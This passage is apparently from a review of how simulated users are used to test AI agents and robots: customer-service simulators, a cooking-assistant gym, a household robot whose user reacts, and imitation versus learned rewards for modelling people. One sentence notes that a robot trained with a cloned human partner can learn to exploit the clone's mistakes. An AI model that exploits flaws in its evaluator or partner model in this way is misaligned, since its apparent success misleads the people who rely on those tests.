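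The agent's results also varied with the user's dialect. It succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 points respectively. The gap in success rates was wider among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1 against 33.4 per cent, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were not significant.

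Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 language models acting as simulated users with 451 people on 165 shopping and airline tasks. Three separate groups of people did every task, so the researchers could measure how much people differ. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched people in four aspects of behaviour, in success rates and in ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

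The simulated customers were too easy to serve. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people but up to 77.8 per cent of the time with simulated customers. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0 per cent of its messages were polite, against 15.3 per cent of people's, and only 1.0 per cent were short, against 29.0 per cent. Simulators also tended to give all the relevant details at once and complained less when something went wrong. Four models that other researchers had trained to simulate users or sound human did not close the gap.

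A simulator can predict success rates well even if it talks very differently from people. GPT-4o's calibration error in this study was 9.6 points, not much more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. But it scored only 31.5 for communication style, while people scored 87.4. When Zhou and colleagues told a smaller model to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits improved, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Their participants were paid to play customers with invented problems, so real customers may differ from both the participants and the simulated users.

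*Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a physical task by testing AI assistants that watch someone work and give spoken-style advice in text. In the main cooking simulator, a language model plays the cook. Designers set the cook's skill, speed, trust in AI and tolerance for interruptions, and the program makes the cook err at chosen moments, for example by forgetting a step.

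The researchers had 45 people each cook with three assistants in the same simulator. Their automatic measure of advice quality agreed with people's preferences in 78.5 per cent of comparisons between two assistants. The simulated cooks resembled people in how often they asked for guidance (a similarity of 0.98) and disagreed with the assistant (0.88), but not in how often they spoke (0.05). They talked much more than people did, possibly because the program kept asking them whether they wanted to say something. An assistant that relies on the cook to report problems could therefore look better in simulation than it would with people.

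Zheng and colleagues also trained a small assistant with simulated novices. Training raised its success rate on held-out cooking scenarios from 33.3 to 42.2 per cent. With a newer language model as the cook, the rate was 64.4 per cent before training and 67.8 per cent after. The untrained assistant therefore gained 31 points from the change of cook, while training added at most 9. The researchers did not test the trained assistant with people.

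### A household robot whose user reacts

Robots that tidy or fetch things without being asked change what the person does next. A test that replays a fixed recording of someone's day leaves this out. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) compared such tests with a simulated home where the user reacts. A language model determines whether the user accepts what the robot did, undoes it or moves the object somewhere else. For example, if the robot puts a cereal bowl on the counter, the user may eat there instead of at the table.

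They tested two earlier methods that predict which objects a person will need. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1.

| Method | Fixed recording | Scripted user | Language-model user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.264 | 0.216 |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.296 | 0.002 |

The scripted user follows the recorded routine, skips anything the robot has already done, and fetches objects from wherever the robot left them. Once the robot makes a mistake, the home no longer looks as it did in the recordings, which leads to more mistakes. The robot also retrains every five days on data that include its own actions, so it can learn its errors as if they were part of the household's routine.

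The choice of simulated user can determine whether a robot seems helpful. STREAK saved the scripted user 20 per cent of her actions, but with the language-model user it created extra work equal to 160 per cent of the actions she would have taken alone. The language-model user can repeatedly put objects back just because the robot moved them, which the scripted user never does. Patel and Chernova's own method saved 31 per cent of the work with the scripted user and 18 per cent with the language-model user. They say that studies with real users should check the language model's reactions, which is especially important here because the two simulated users gave opposite results for STREAK.

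### Imitation compared with a learned reward

Imitation avoids the assumption that people maximise a reward, but it usually needs more data. In the merging comparison, the black-box model needed far more data than the reward-based one. Levine and Koltun used inverse reinforcement learning to learn driving styles from sixteen 13-second examples, whereas each Overcooked clone learned from about 18,000 time steps of play in a single layout. The clones were still poor models of people in two of the five layouts. They also depended on human judgement, since Carroll and colleagues designed 64 features for them by hand and added a rule that made a clone move at random if it got stuck.

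Reward-based models also have a limited advantage in new situations. If a clone makes an odd move in 1 per cent of its steps, it has less than a 2 per cent chance of getting through a 400-step game without one. Each odd move can lead to a situation that no recording covers, where the clone's next action is little more than a guess. This may be why the networks that Jiang and colleagues trained on real drivers crashed so often. A learned reward still penalises collisions in unfamiliar situations, but the agents in the Delft study had a learned reward and often crashed too.

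A robot that trains with a clone can also learn to exploit the clone's mistakes. Carroll and colleagues suggest repeatedly recording people with the latest version of the robot and retraining the clone on those recordings. This would capture people's reactions to that robot, which are missing from data on ordinary traffic. But it would also expose people to robots that are still learning, which is acceptable in a cooking game but dangerous on a motorway.

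Imitation has a clearer advantage in testing. A test with a clone might show that people don't maximise the reward the robot assumes, whereas a test with an ideal user can't. The test is stronger if researchers fit the training partner and the test partner to different people, as Carroll and Jiang did. Even then, two models built by the same method can share a flaw. Neither of the Overcooked clones could adapt to its partner, so only the study with people showed how much the self-play agents benefited when their partners adapted to them.

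Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. This is sensible for customer service, where failures are common enough to count. Serious failures in a merge should be rare, so a small study with people can easily miss them. If 60 people each drive past a robot once without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as 5 per cent. Simulated drivers can supply millions of encounters, but they imitate recordings that contain few near-crashes, so they are least reliable in the situations that matter most for safety.
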